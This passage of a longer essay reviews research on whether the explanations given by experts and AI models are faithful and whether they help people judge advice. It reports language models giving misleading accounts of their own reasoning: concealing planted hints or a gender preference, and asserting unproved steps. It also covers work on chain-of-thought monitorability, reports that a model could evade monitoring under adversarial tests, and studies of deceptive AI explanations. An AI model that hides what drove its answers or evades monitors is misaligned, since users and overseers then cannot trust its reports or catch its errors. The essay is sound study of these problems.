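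Neither condition requires experts to be able to explain their judgments. Kahneman and Klein describe a study of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. At first, the nurses couldn't say how they knew. The researchers questioned them about particular cases and worked out which signs they were responding to. Some of these signs weren't yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. If a nurse had used a textbook to explain her judgment, she might have cited signs she hadn't relied on.

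Practice improves experts' judgments but not their explanations, because the feedback they get is about the judgments. If a biopsy finds only scar tissue, the radiologist learns that her verdict was wrong. But she can't learn from any test result that the nodule's border didn't influence her, so she could repeat the same mistaken explanation for thirty years while her verdicts become more accurate. Nisbett and Wilson make a similar point about an insomniac who blames his sleeplessness on stress. If he sleeps well during a very stressful week, he can decide that the stress exhausted him and keep his theory.

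Feedback can also train an expert badly. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a physician in early twentieth-century New York who was good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues to confirm his hunches but didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was infecting them and his predictions kept coming true. He could have described his method quite faithfully. A patient who hears that a doctor has years of experience still needs to know whether the doctor finds out about wrong judgments. Kahneman later wrote in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that radiologists get little such feedback compared with anaesthetists, who quickly see the effects of what they do.

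### Can invented reasons be useful?

The psychologist Fiery Cushman argues in *Rationalization is Rational* (2020) that rationalization, or making up reasons for what one has already done, can be a way of learning. As he describes it, a person acts, works out what beliefs and desires would have made the action rational, and then adopts them as her own. He calls this a useful fiction. It is fiction because the action came from something like habit, instinct or a social norm and not from reasoning, but it can be useful because these influences often contain information that the person has never put into words.

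Suppose a hiker turns back from a slope because it makes her uneasy. She then decides that the snow there must be unstable, though she didn't reason about the snow before turning back. If her unease came from years in the mountains, the snow may well be unstable, and she can now use that belief to avoid similar slopes on her next route and tell other people about it. Cushman compares this to working out what someone else thinks from what they do, except that the hiker is interpreting her own behavior.

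Other researchers published objections alongside the article. Jake Quilty-Dunn replied that much rationalization protects people's view of themselves against evidence that they are incompetent or immoral, which may keep them motivated but doesn't help them learn about the world. Hugo Mercier argued that rationalizations mainly serve to manage a person's reputation. Kyle Stanford, Ashley Thomas and Barbara Sarnecka suggested that rationalizations make people more predictable, and so more attractive as partners, sometimes at the expense of accurate beliefs. Cushman's theory can allow for these other functions, since one habit can have several uses. But a listener has reason to care which function an explanation serves, because a radiologist who is defending her competence will look for reasons even when her verdict was bad.

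Cushman's argument is about what people gain by rationalizing. Their reasons don't necessarily give a listener grounds for more confidence, because the listener may already have counted the evidence those reasons came from. Suppose the patient starts at even odds that the nodule is malignant, and knows that the radiologist is right 80% of the time, whether a nodule is malignant or benign. Her verdict that it is malignant has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, which raises his probability to 80%. She then adds that the border must be irregular, but she believes this only because she has judged the nodule malignant. If the patient also applies the likelihood ratio of 3 for an irregular border, he gets odds of 12 to 1, or 92%. He should still be at 80%, because the second step counts her verdict again.

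If the radiologist looks at the border again and would have told the patient if it were smooth, her statement does give him new information, though he has to consider whether her verdict influenced what she saw. The doctor can look for herself. If the border is irregular and the radiologist's verdict didn't depend on it, the doctor has two separate pieces of evidence and can properly reach 92%. If the radiologist had judged by the border alone, the doctor would learn nothing from seeing it that she hadn't already learned from the verdict. An unfaithful explanation can therefore add more than a faithful one for a listener who already trusts the verdict and can check the reasons.

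Reasons that an expert works out from her own reliable judgments can also help other people learn, as long as somebody tests those reasons. A hospital could teach new nurses the signs that the neonatal nurses were using, and use blood tests to check whether babies who showed those signs had infections. Nobody would then need to trust the nurses' account of how they had known.

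## How closely do AI systems' explanations match how they reached their answers?

Unlike with a radiologist, researchers can ask an AI system the same question a hundred times without it remembering earlier attempts, change one word of the question, rewrite its reasoning halfway through, and record all of its internal computation. But the recording consists of billions of numbers, which nobody can read directly as a train of thought. Most researchers therefore compare the factors an explanation cites with those that affect the answer, as psychologists did with the Plymouth doctors.

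Findings depend partly on where the explanation comes from. A separate program can fit an explanation to the system's behavior from outside. A language model can also write its own, either after giving its answer or as reasoning before it answers.

### Explanations fitted from outside

LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017) are widely used methods for fitting an explanation to a system. To explain why the nodule network output "malignant", LIME makes many copies of the scan with different patches greyed out and runs the network on each copy. It then gives each patch a weight, chosen so that the weights of the visible patches in each copy add up as closely as possible to the network's output for that copy. Copies that resemble the original scan count for more. If the output usually drops when the nodule's border is greyed out, the border gets a large weight. The regressions on the doctors' ratings work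 in much the same way, but LIME's weights apply only to this scan and others close to it.

SHAP borrows a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Suppose the network gives the average scan a malignancy score of 20 and this one a score of 80, and that only the nodule's border and size matter. SHAP estimates what the score would be if only the border were known (say 50) or only the size (say 30). Adding the border first raises the score by 30, from 20 to 50. Adding it second raises the score by 50, from 30 to 80. The border is credited with the average of the two, which is 40, and size with the average of 10 and 30, which is 20. Together they account for the 60-point difference between this scan and the average one. Ten features can be added in more than three million orders, so programs usually estimate the average.

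Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that both methods assume a linear structure, in which the effects of features add up. In the example, however, the border alone raises the score by 30 and the size alone by 10, but together they raise it by 60, and SHAP splits the extra 20 equally between them. A doctor who saw only the final figures couldn't tell that the network responds to the combination. She also wouldn't learn the steps from the scan to the score, though the figures might show her that the network had responded to the nodule and not to a label in the corner of the image.

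### Explaining an answer after giving it

A language model's description of how it reached an answer may be wrong even when the question is very simple. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues recount a 2025 experiment by researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. The researchers traced which internal steps contributed to the answer when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found several processes running in parallel. One roughly estimated the sum of a number near 36 and a number near 60. Another determined that the last digit was 5, because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9, write down the 5, and carry the one.

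The answer and the stated method are both correct. Anyone who follows the method will get 95, so it is a very good rationale and is enough for a person who only wants the sum. But it isn't faithful to how the model reached the answer, which could matter to someone who wants to know whether the model will also add two ten-digit numbers correctly. Carrying the one properly works for numbers of any length, while a rough estimate and a last digit don't settle the digits in between.

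The model's description may have arisen in much the same way as the explanations that Nisbett and Wilson collected. Many books and websites explain carrying, but hardly anyone writes about adding by combining an estimate of the sum with its last digit, so a model trained on human writing would probably give the textbook account however it had computed the answer.

Other unfaithful explanations leave out something the listener would want to know. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. One was a highly intelligent and compassionate 54-year-old man, and the other was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was excellent at solving problems. Across 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing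 else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. One explanation for choosing the younger woman cited her problem-solving skills, and one for choosing the older woman cited her age and experience. None of the explanations mentioned gender.

An employer could check these reasons against the applications and find them accurate. Only someone who saw the answers to both versions could tell that the model was favouring women and that its reasons changed to support that preference.

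Matton and colleagues turned this comparison into a general test. A second language model lists the facts in a question and changes them one at a time. The researchers then compare how much each change shifts the tested model's answers with how often its explanations cite that fact as an influence. On medical questions, GPT-3.5 and the newer GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all gave some misleading explanations of which evidence had influenced their answers.

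### Reasoning written before the answer

A language model generates text one piece at a time, and each new piece depends on everything before it. If the model has written "24% of 30% is 7.2%" before choosing between five possible answers, the choice depends partly on those words. A chain of thought can therefore help cause the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards.

A chain of thought can influence a model's answer and still leave out what decided it. Suppose a question begins with "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", a hint that researchers have used in experiments. The hint can affect the answer directly, because it is still in the text when the model answers, and it can also affect which reasons the model writes down. The chain of thought might then consist of true statements that favour C, and the model might not have answered C without them, but it would have written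 different statements if the professor had favoured B. This puts a reader in the same position as someone listening to Yudkowsky's clever arguer, who selects evidence for a conclusion chosen in advance. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found that chains of thought that never mention a hint can carry part of its influence on the answer.

Barez and colleagues suspect that some omission is unavoidable because a model runs many calculations at once but has to write its explanation one step at a time. To divide 24 by 3, a model may simultaneously recall a memorised answer, recognise 24 from the eight times table and carry out the division. Its written explanation will usually include only one of these. They note that the evidence for this comes mostly from smaller models.

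### Does the text mention a planted hint?

The most common test of a chain of thought uses hints like the professor's opinion. Researchers ask a question, ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer, and look at the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer. The hint presumably made the difference in these cases, so they check whether the chain of thought mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues published an influential early version in 2023, in which the correct option was always in the same position in the examples that the model saw. According to Barez and colleagues, this lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on a later set of questions, and the models' explanations never mentioned the position. (Nobody in Nisbett and Wilson's study mentioned the position of the stockings either.)

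In 2025, Anthropic's paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* applied the test to *reasoning models*, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. They also cite a study by James Chua and Owain Evans in which R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek V3, which isn't a reasoning model. Training a model to reason at length seems to make it acknowledge hints more often, but R1's two scores show how much the result depends on the details of the test.

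These percentages are easy to misread because they cover only the questions where a hint changed the model's answer. Suppose a hint changes a model's answer to 100 questions out of 1,000. If the model mentions the hint in 25% of those cases, 75 chains of thought leave it out. The figure doesn't describe the other 900 questions.

Zaman and Srivastava got even worse scores from three small models, with at least 80% of the relevant chains of thought leaving out the hint. But they argue that an omission makes an explanation incomplete and doesn't show that the rest of it is false. To see whether the models could mention the hint at all, they generated many answers to each question and estimated how often at least one in a given number of attempts would mention it. With the professor's hint and 16 attempts, the estimate was nearly 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. Extra attempts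 made little difference when the hint was in the question's formatting or in hidden-looking metadata.

The 90% is less reassuring than it sounds. If each attempt has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, then

chance that at least one of 16 mentions it = 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89,

but a user who asks once gets only one attempt. Zaman and Srivastava are right that an incomplete explanation can contain true and useful information about how the model reached its answer. For someone who wants to know why the model said C when it would otherwise have said B, though, the hint is the very thing that the explanation needed to include.

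### Does changing the text change the answer?

Researchers can also tamper with the chain of thought to see whether the model's answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut chains short, reworded them and inserted mistakes. The chain of thought changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems.

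One possible reason is that the model needed the written steps for the algebra. Without them, it answered 96% of the easiest science questions correctly but only 28% of the algebra problems. This can't be the whole explanation, because the model's answers to a set of logic questions also depended heavily on the written steps, even though writing them raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%.

If a model would have given the same answer without its chain of thought, it had probably settled on the answer already, and the reasoning was post hoc. Such reasoning could still be faithful. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gives some evidence that post hoc reasoning and unfaithfulness are separate problems. Models mostly gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought when they already leaned strongly towards it, but unfaithfulness on its own was more common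 when they leaned only weakly.

Tests that alter the chain of thought can contradict the hint test. Zaman and Srivastava took chains of thought that had failed to mention a hint and replaced each one with three dots. In many of their experiments this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one it changed 60%. The text had some effect on those answers, even though it left out the hint. Barez and colleagues add that altered text may be unlike anything in the model's training, so an answer may also change because the alteration itself disrupted the model.

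### The same question the other way round

Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looks for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions. The researchers wrote 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions comparing two things by size, date, location and so on. The second question in each pair reverses the order of the two things, so the correct answer to one question is yes and to the other is no.

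For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no in 198 of 200 attempts, typically explaining that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina is in the southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it still answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In many of these responses, it argued that one place can't meaningfully be south of another on a different continent.

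Someone who saw only the first answer would have a correct claim and a sound argument for it. The second answer suggests that the argument didn't produce the claim, because a model that was really comparing hemispheres would have used the same comparison both times.

Arcuschin and colleagues collected ten responses to each question and counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met strict conditions. The model had to do much better on one version than on the other, with a gap of at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to all questions of that type also had to lean towards yes or no, and the lean had to point to the wrong answer on the version that it did worse on. These are the results for eleven of the models they tested, all from 2024 and 2025:

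| Model | Unfaithful pairs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | 12.57–14.47% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | 6.68–8.16% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | 5.85–7.24% |
| Alibaba's Qwen 32B | 4.50% | 3.92–5.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | 1.76–2.60% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% | 1.47–2.23% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% | 0.92–1.55% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% | 0.31–0.70% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% | 0.22–0.55% |
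| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% | 0.06–0.27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with short extended thinking | 0.04% | 0.00–0.10% |

R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet left most of the hints out of their explanations in the Anthropic study, yet they look almost perfectly faithful in this test. The results are compatible because the tests count different things. The hint test includes only cases where researchers know that something improper changed the answer, while the pair test counts all the pairs and can detect a leaning only if it is strong enough to make the model answer wrongly. Neither figure is the share of a model's explanations that are unfaithful, which nobody has a way to measure.

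Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the order of the words might also have led a model to recall different facts, which it then reported faithfully. In well over half of the unfaithful pairs, the model did change its facts, for instance by giving the same film two release dates. But in 18% of its unfaithful pairs, a typical model used the same facts both times and changed only the argument. The researchers also examined the activity inside one model, Llama 3.3 70B, before it had written any reasoning. They could use this activity to predict about two thirds of the variation in how often the model would answer yes to different types of question, so its leaning toward an answer was partly present before it wrote any reasons.

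More reasoning didn't always help. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet could think for much longer, its rate rose from 0.04% to 0.25%. It had often declined to answer for lack of information under the shorter limit, but under the longer one it sometimes made up reasons for a yes or a no.

Arcuschin and colleagues found a different problem in difficult mathematics. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, had to find every positive whole number *n* for which an equation has solutions. It showed that 1 works, tried one example for 2, which failed, and then wrote that "careful examination" ruled out every number from 2 upwards. Its final answer was correct but unproved. When the researchers showed the same model this step in a separate conversation, it classified the step as invalid. A reader who can follow the mathematics would also notice the gap, without knowing how the model works. They conclude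 that a chain of thought is more useful for discounting a badly reasoned answer than for certifying a good one.

### Can an observer predict the next answer?

As models improve, they fall for fewer planted hints and make fewer mistakes on factual questions. These improvements leave both tests with fewer cases to examine, even if the explanations haven't become more faithful. Mayne and colleagues therefore test whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. If a model says that a patient probably has heart disease because of his age, it should be more likely to change its answer for a younger patient.

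They tested 18 models, including some from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases. The cases came from real sets of data about subjects such as diabetes, breast cancer, income and moral dilemmas, and those in a pair differed in at most two features. Five other language models acted as observers. Each saw the first case and the tested model's answer, and predicted its answer to the second case, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

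gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If observers are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%.

Every model's explanations helped the observers, correcting between 11.0% and 36.5% of their mistakes. The average was 43% for the diabetes cases but only 6% for the moral dilemmas. Some of the remaining mistakes were unavoidable, because a model doesn't always give the same answer to the same question.

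Some explanations made observers worse at predicting the model's answers. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue. Its explanation was that, on principle, it does not take active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if it leads all five observers to the wrong prediction. This happened in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 15.1% for the smallest model tested.

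An explanation could help observers without containing any inside information, just as strangers could guess what had influenced the women who rated job applicants for Nisbett and Bellows. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in all five model families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. The researchers take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Still, an outsider who had seen only the case and the answer could provide about nine tenths of the benefit.

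This is still good news for a doctor who wants to know when a system's verdict would change, since an explanation can help her predict that even if it doesn't come from self-knowledge. She should be more careful about relying on an explanation for any single patient, because the gains are averages over short descriptions with two possible answers. Mayne and colleagues warn that the gains may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

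### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

Barez and colleagues count a chain of thought as faithful only if its steps are sound, the answer depends on them, and they include every relevant influence on the answer. They think current chains of thought often fail this standard. Yet they estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers on the technique treat it as a way to interpret a model, including 16 of the 42 papers on medicine. They would keep using chains of thought to communicate with people, but wouldn't count them as explanations of the model without further checks.

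They also describe the opposing view, that a textbook explanation can help a doctor to verify a diagnosis even if the model reached it by matching the patient to similar cases from its training. Barez and colleagues reply that such explanations could hide systematic errors and lead people to trust the model too much. (Whether they do is something that experiments on users can test.)

Others think critics have drawn too much from the hint experiments. In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist argues that Turpin's results refute the naive view that the question affects the answer only through the written reasoning, but leave open how much of that reasoning is real. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, reports experiments in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) suggesting that the text might contain enough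 information for developers to monitor a model in practice. METR proposes treating a chain of thought as a scratchpad that helps a model with long or complicated tasks, rather than as the model's account of itself.

If a model uses its written reasoning as a scratchpad, the text should be most informative when the model needs it to reach the answer. A person who adds 36 and 59 in their head can describe the method wrongly, but someone who multiplies two six-digit numbers on paper usually relies on the written steps. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind similarly distinguished in 2025 between written reasoning that rationalises an answer and reasoning that is used to compute it. They found that models could use a simple hint without revealing it, but had much more trouble hiding their reasoning when they had to write it out to solve the task.

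This evidence is compatible with most of what Barez and colleagues say, because the two largely concern different tasks. A model that recognises a malignant nodule in one step doesn't need to write anything first, so any reasons it writes may have little to do with the diagnosis. When a model works out a drug dose from a patient's weight, age and kidney function, its written arithmetic is more likely to be what produced the dose. Even then, the text may not show why the model chose that drug.

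More capable models may also be able to do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models gave less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks they studied, though Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend with size among leading commercial models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation as reporting "a substantial decrease" in how well others can monitor its chain of thought, compared with earlier models. Monitorability is narrower than faithfulness. It concerns whether a reader can detect particular kinds of behaviour from the text, which can be possible even when the text omits a great deal.

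In its safety overview of Astra, OpenAI says that models of this class could evade its monitoring under adversarial conditions. This finding comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate safety and security restrictions. It saw no sign that Astra was hiding reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. This fits the idea that written reasoning is most informative when the model needs it to complete the task.

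Astra's design may matter too. Fortune (2026) reports that it uses "looped Transformers", which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, allowing more computation before the model writes its next word. Several safety experts told the magazine they feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until people couldn't follow models' reasoning steps at all, though they weren't necessarily worried about Astra's own reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping chains of thought monitorable.

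## Do explanations help people tell good advice from bad?

Barez and colleagues worry that a plausible but unfaithful explanation will lead people to trust an AI system too much. Experiments on users can test this, but researchers measure different things. Some ask users how much they trust the system. Others count how many correct decisions users make, or check whether users follow the advice when it's right and reject it when it's wrong.

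An explanation can improve one of these results and worsen another. Suppose a system judges 80 of 100 nodules correctly. A doctor accepts 60 of its 80 correct verdicts and 10 of its 20 mistaken ones, and gives the opposite verdict whenever she rejects one, so she judges 70 nodules correctly (60 + 10). When the system's verdicts come with explanations, she accepts 76 correct verdicts and 18 mistaken ones. She trusts the system more and now judges 78 nodules correctly (76 + 2), but she catches only two of its mistakes instead of ten. She would have judged 80 correctly by accepting every verdict. If the explanations had helped her tell good advice from bad, she might have accepted 68 correct verdicts and only 4 mistaken ones, and judged 84 nodules correctly (68 + 16).

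More trust isn't always better. In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi treat trust as relying on something without monitoring it. They describe an apparent paradox in medicine, where the public can trust AI only if it trusts doctors not to trust AI completely.

### Advice that a user can verify

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) examines when a person and an AI system together make better decisions than either would alone. It argues that an explanation helps them do so only to the extent that it lets the person verify the system's advice.

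In their clearest example, an AI system reports whether a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. If it answers only "yes", the user has to trust the answer or solve the maze. If it also draws the route, the user can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. This check can confirm that a route exists but can't rule one out, because there may be another route even if the drawn one crosses a wall.

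When users can check answers like this, even a very inaccurate system can help them. Fok and Weld imagine someone who identifies 80% of images correctly without help, and a system that is right only 10% of the time but whose explanations always reveal whether it is right. The person accepts the correct answers and works out the rest alone, so

accuracy = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82.

Whether an explanation lets people verify an answer depends on the task as well as the type of explanation. Suppose a system highlights the words that led to its answer. If the question is where Einstein was born, and the highlighted words in a trusted encyclopedia are "born in Ulm", the reader can verify the answer. If the question is whether a film review is favourable, the system may highlight praise for the special effects but miss the final sentence, which calls the film terrible. The highlighting could accurately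 show how the system reached the wrong answer and still persuade a reader to accept it.

Fok and Weld support their theory with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. They judge that the explanations allowed verification in five of these, including the maze study, and in all five the person and the system together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did just as well when they saw only the system's answer and its confidence.

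This pattern is striking, but the results were already published when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification. For example, they count written reasons about a long document as unverifiable in one study, where the benefit didn't appear. They count such reasons as verifiable in a similar study, where people could interact with the system and the benefit did appear. A stricter test would measure how easily people can verify the advice, before anyone knows whether the explanations help.

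They also say that faithfulness is "largely irrelevant" to whether an explanation improves a decision. Someone who solves a problem by intuition and justifies the answer afterwards gives an unfaithful explanation, but it is good enough if the listener can check it. A complete list of the weights in a large statistical model is faithful, but nobody could use it to check an answer.

A faithful explanation can expose a bad answer. If a system diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, the doctor has reason to disregard the diagnosis. Fok and Weld think this seldom helps much, because systems often make mistakes for believable reasons. Even when the reason is wrong, the diagnosis may be right, so the doctor must make her own from the beginning.

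They apply the theory only to single decisions. They accept that faithful explanations may help engineers find faults in a system, or help users learn its strengths over time and predict how it will perform on new kinds of cases. Many decisions can't be verified when people make them. For example, no explanation lets people check today whether a prisoner will reoffend after release.

For such cases, Fok and Weld object to the usual definition of *appropriate reliance* as following advice that turns out to be right and rejecting advice that turns out to be wrong. If two people with identical loan applications get the same prediction, and one repays while the other doesn't, then under this definition the bank should have followed the prediction for only one of them. They prefer to ask whether the user followed the system when it was more likely than the user to be right. By that standard, a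 patient can be right to follow an accurate system even when it makes a mistake.

### Heat maps for factory workers and radiologists

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, tested explanations on people doing tasks from their own jobs. At a Siemens factory, 48 workers each inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which showed defects. In an online experiment, 113 American radiologists each looked at 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed a lesion. Everyone saw a score from an AI system, and a randomly chosen group in each experiment also saw a heat map of the parts of the image that contributed to the score.

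Senoner and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items and the share of normal items that a person judges correctly. The heat maps raised it from 88.6% to 96.3% for the factory workers and from 79.1% to 83.8% for the radiologists. Neither group took longer to decide. How often people went along with the system tells a less simple story:

| | Accepted correct advice | Accepted wrong advice | Difference |
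|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, score only | 93.5% | 13.6% | 79.9 points |
| Factory workers, score and heat map | 98.6% | 3.1% | 95.5 points |
| Radiologists, score only | 72.4% | 42.3% | 30.1 points |
| Radiologists, score and heat map | 82.1% | 49.2% | 32.9 points |

With heat maps, the factory workers accepted more correct advice and overruled more wrong advice. The radiologists accepted more of both, so they became more accurate mainly by agreeing with a system that was usually right. Senoner and colleagues write in their discussion that experts with heat maps were more likely to overrule wrong predictions, but this was true only of the factory workers. Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025) repeat the claim in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, where they use the radiologists' results to defend explanations that only approximate how a system works.

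The system's reported accuracy implies that it was wrong about only five images in each experiment, so the figures for wrong advice depend heavily on those five images. Because no group worked without AI, the experiments also can't show that people did better with the system than without it.

Fok and Weld's theory plausibly explains the difference between the two groups. The factory workers had a picture of a faultless board beside each image, so when the heat map highlighted a spot, they could see whether a part was missing. This check takes little training, and people recruited online who had never inspected circuit boards gained 6.3 percentage points from the heat maps. A radiologist can also look at the highlighted part of an X-ray, but may still be unsure whether the shadow there is a lesion.

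Medical studies of other systems also give mixed results. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* counts 53 studies in which explanations or statements of uncertainty featured prominently, and reports both positive and negative effects.

### Explanations from language models

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied the reasons that language models give for their answers, without assuming that those reasons reflect how the models reached the answers. Their 308 participants answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was correct, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with links to sources.

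Explanations made people more likely to follow both correct and incorrect answers. Sources made them more likely to follow correct answers, though less so than explanations did, and less likely to follow incorrect ones. Three of the 12 explanations for incorrect answers contradicted themselves, and people followed those answers less often than incorrect answers with no explanation. Three is a small number, and the researchers hadn't planted the contradictions, so those explanations may have differed from the others in other ways. But the result fits the idea that people can use the flaws they are able to see, since they can notice a contradiction without knowing the subject.

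Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, chose questions that participants would struggle to check. They gave 125 people who had finished high school eight problems each from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each problem came with an answer from DeepSeek R1, which was wrong half the time, and participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly. The researchers assigned 25 people at random to each of five groups:

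| Shown with the problem | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Answer and the model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Answer and a summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

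In their abstract, Palod and colleagues say that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. These figures don't support such a strong claim. People who saw the full reasoning did as well overall as those who saw the two-sided explanation, and they accepted wrong answers no more often than people who saw only the answer. Each group made only about 200 judgments, so chance could easily account for a seven-point gap.

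The two-sided explanation did lead people to accept the fewest wrong answers, which would matter if accepting a wrong answer were worse than rejecting a right one. The one-sided argument led them to accept the most. On problems that participants said they couldn't solve, they judged 47% of answers correctly without an explanation and 51% with the one-sided argument, but 57% to 59% in the other three groups. So an explanation may help people judge an answer even when they couldn't have worked it out themselves.

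Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes 83% of the time for the one-sided arguments but only 56.5% of the time for the full reasoning. Yet a different model had written the arguments after R1 had answered, so they couldn't have played any part in producing the answer. R1 wrote the full reasoning before giving its answer, though that reasoning may not be faithful either. As Jacovi and Goldberg warned, people can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation.

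These ratings went with very different decisions. People accepted 87% of answers when they found the full reasoning helpful and 36% when they didn't. The published percentages imply that they found it helpful for about 62% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones, which is a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. A reader starting from even odds should therefore end up just 55% confident in an answer with helpful-looking reasoning. (Participants rated the reasoning after judging the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already accepted the answer.)

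*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports an experiment in which people looked for errors in flawed chains of thought. Their trust depended most on whether they agreed with the model's answer, and those who agreed more and trusted more found fewer errors. They were particularly poor at noticing missing steps, perhaps because they assumed the steps were too obvious to write down.

### Explanations meant to mislead

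In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested explanations that argued for the wrong answer. In their experiment, 1,192 Americans each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then saw feedback from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and could change their rating. Half the participants saw only "This is true" or "This is false", and the other half also saw a reason. About half of the feedback was wrong.

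A wrong label alone raised people's belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered their belief in true ones by 1.72. A misleading explanation increased these effects by another 0.32 and 0.72 points, so most of the total effect came from the label. People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking weren't significantly more resistant. People who said they knew the subject were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading a misleading explanation.

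People were less misled by explanations that were logically invalid, meaning that the label wouldn't follow even if the explanation were true. Invalid explanations left belief in false headlines 0.35 points lower than valid ones did, though they made no significant difference for true headlines. Readers can notice invalid reasoning even when they can't check the facts. For example, someone who can't look up whether a network hired a politician's former campaign manager can still notice that the hiring wouldn't prove that the network plans to expand.

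Danry and colleagues also conclude that misleading explanations are more persuasive than honest ones, because the misleading ones changed people's ratings of headlines more. They hadn't planned this comparison, and the difference may partly reflect people's initial ratings. Someone who already rates a headline as true can't raise that rating much when an honest explanation confirms it. The trivia results also need some caution, because the researchers treated "The black box in a plane is black" as true and classed the correct explanation that black boxes are orange as deceptive.

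In four experiments reported in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a language model that researchers had instructed to argue either for or against it. The model could persuade people to believe a conspiracy theory.

### Explanations as signs of competence

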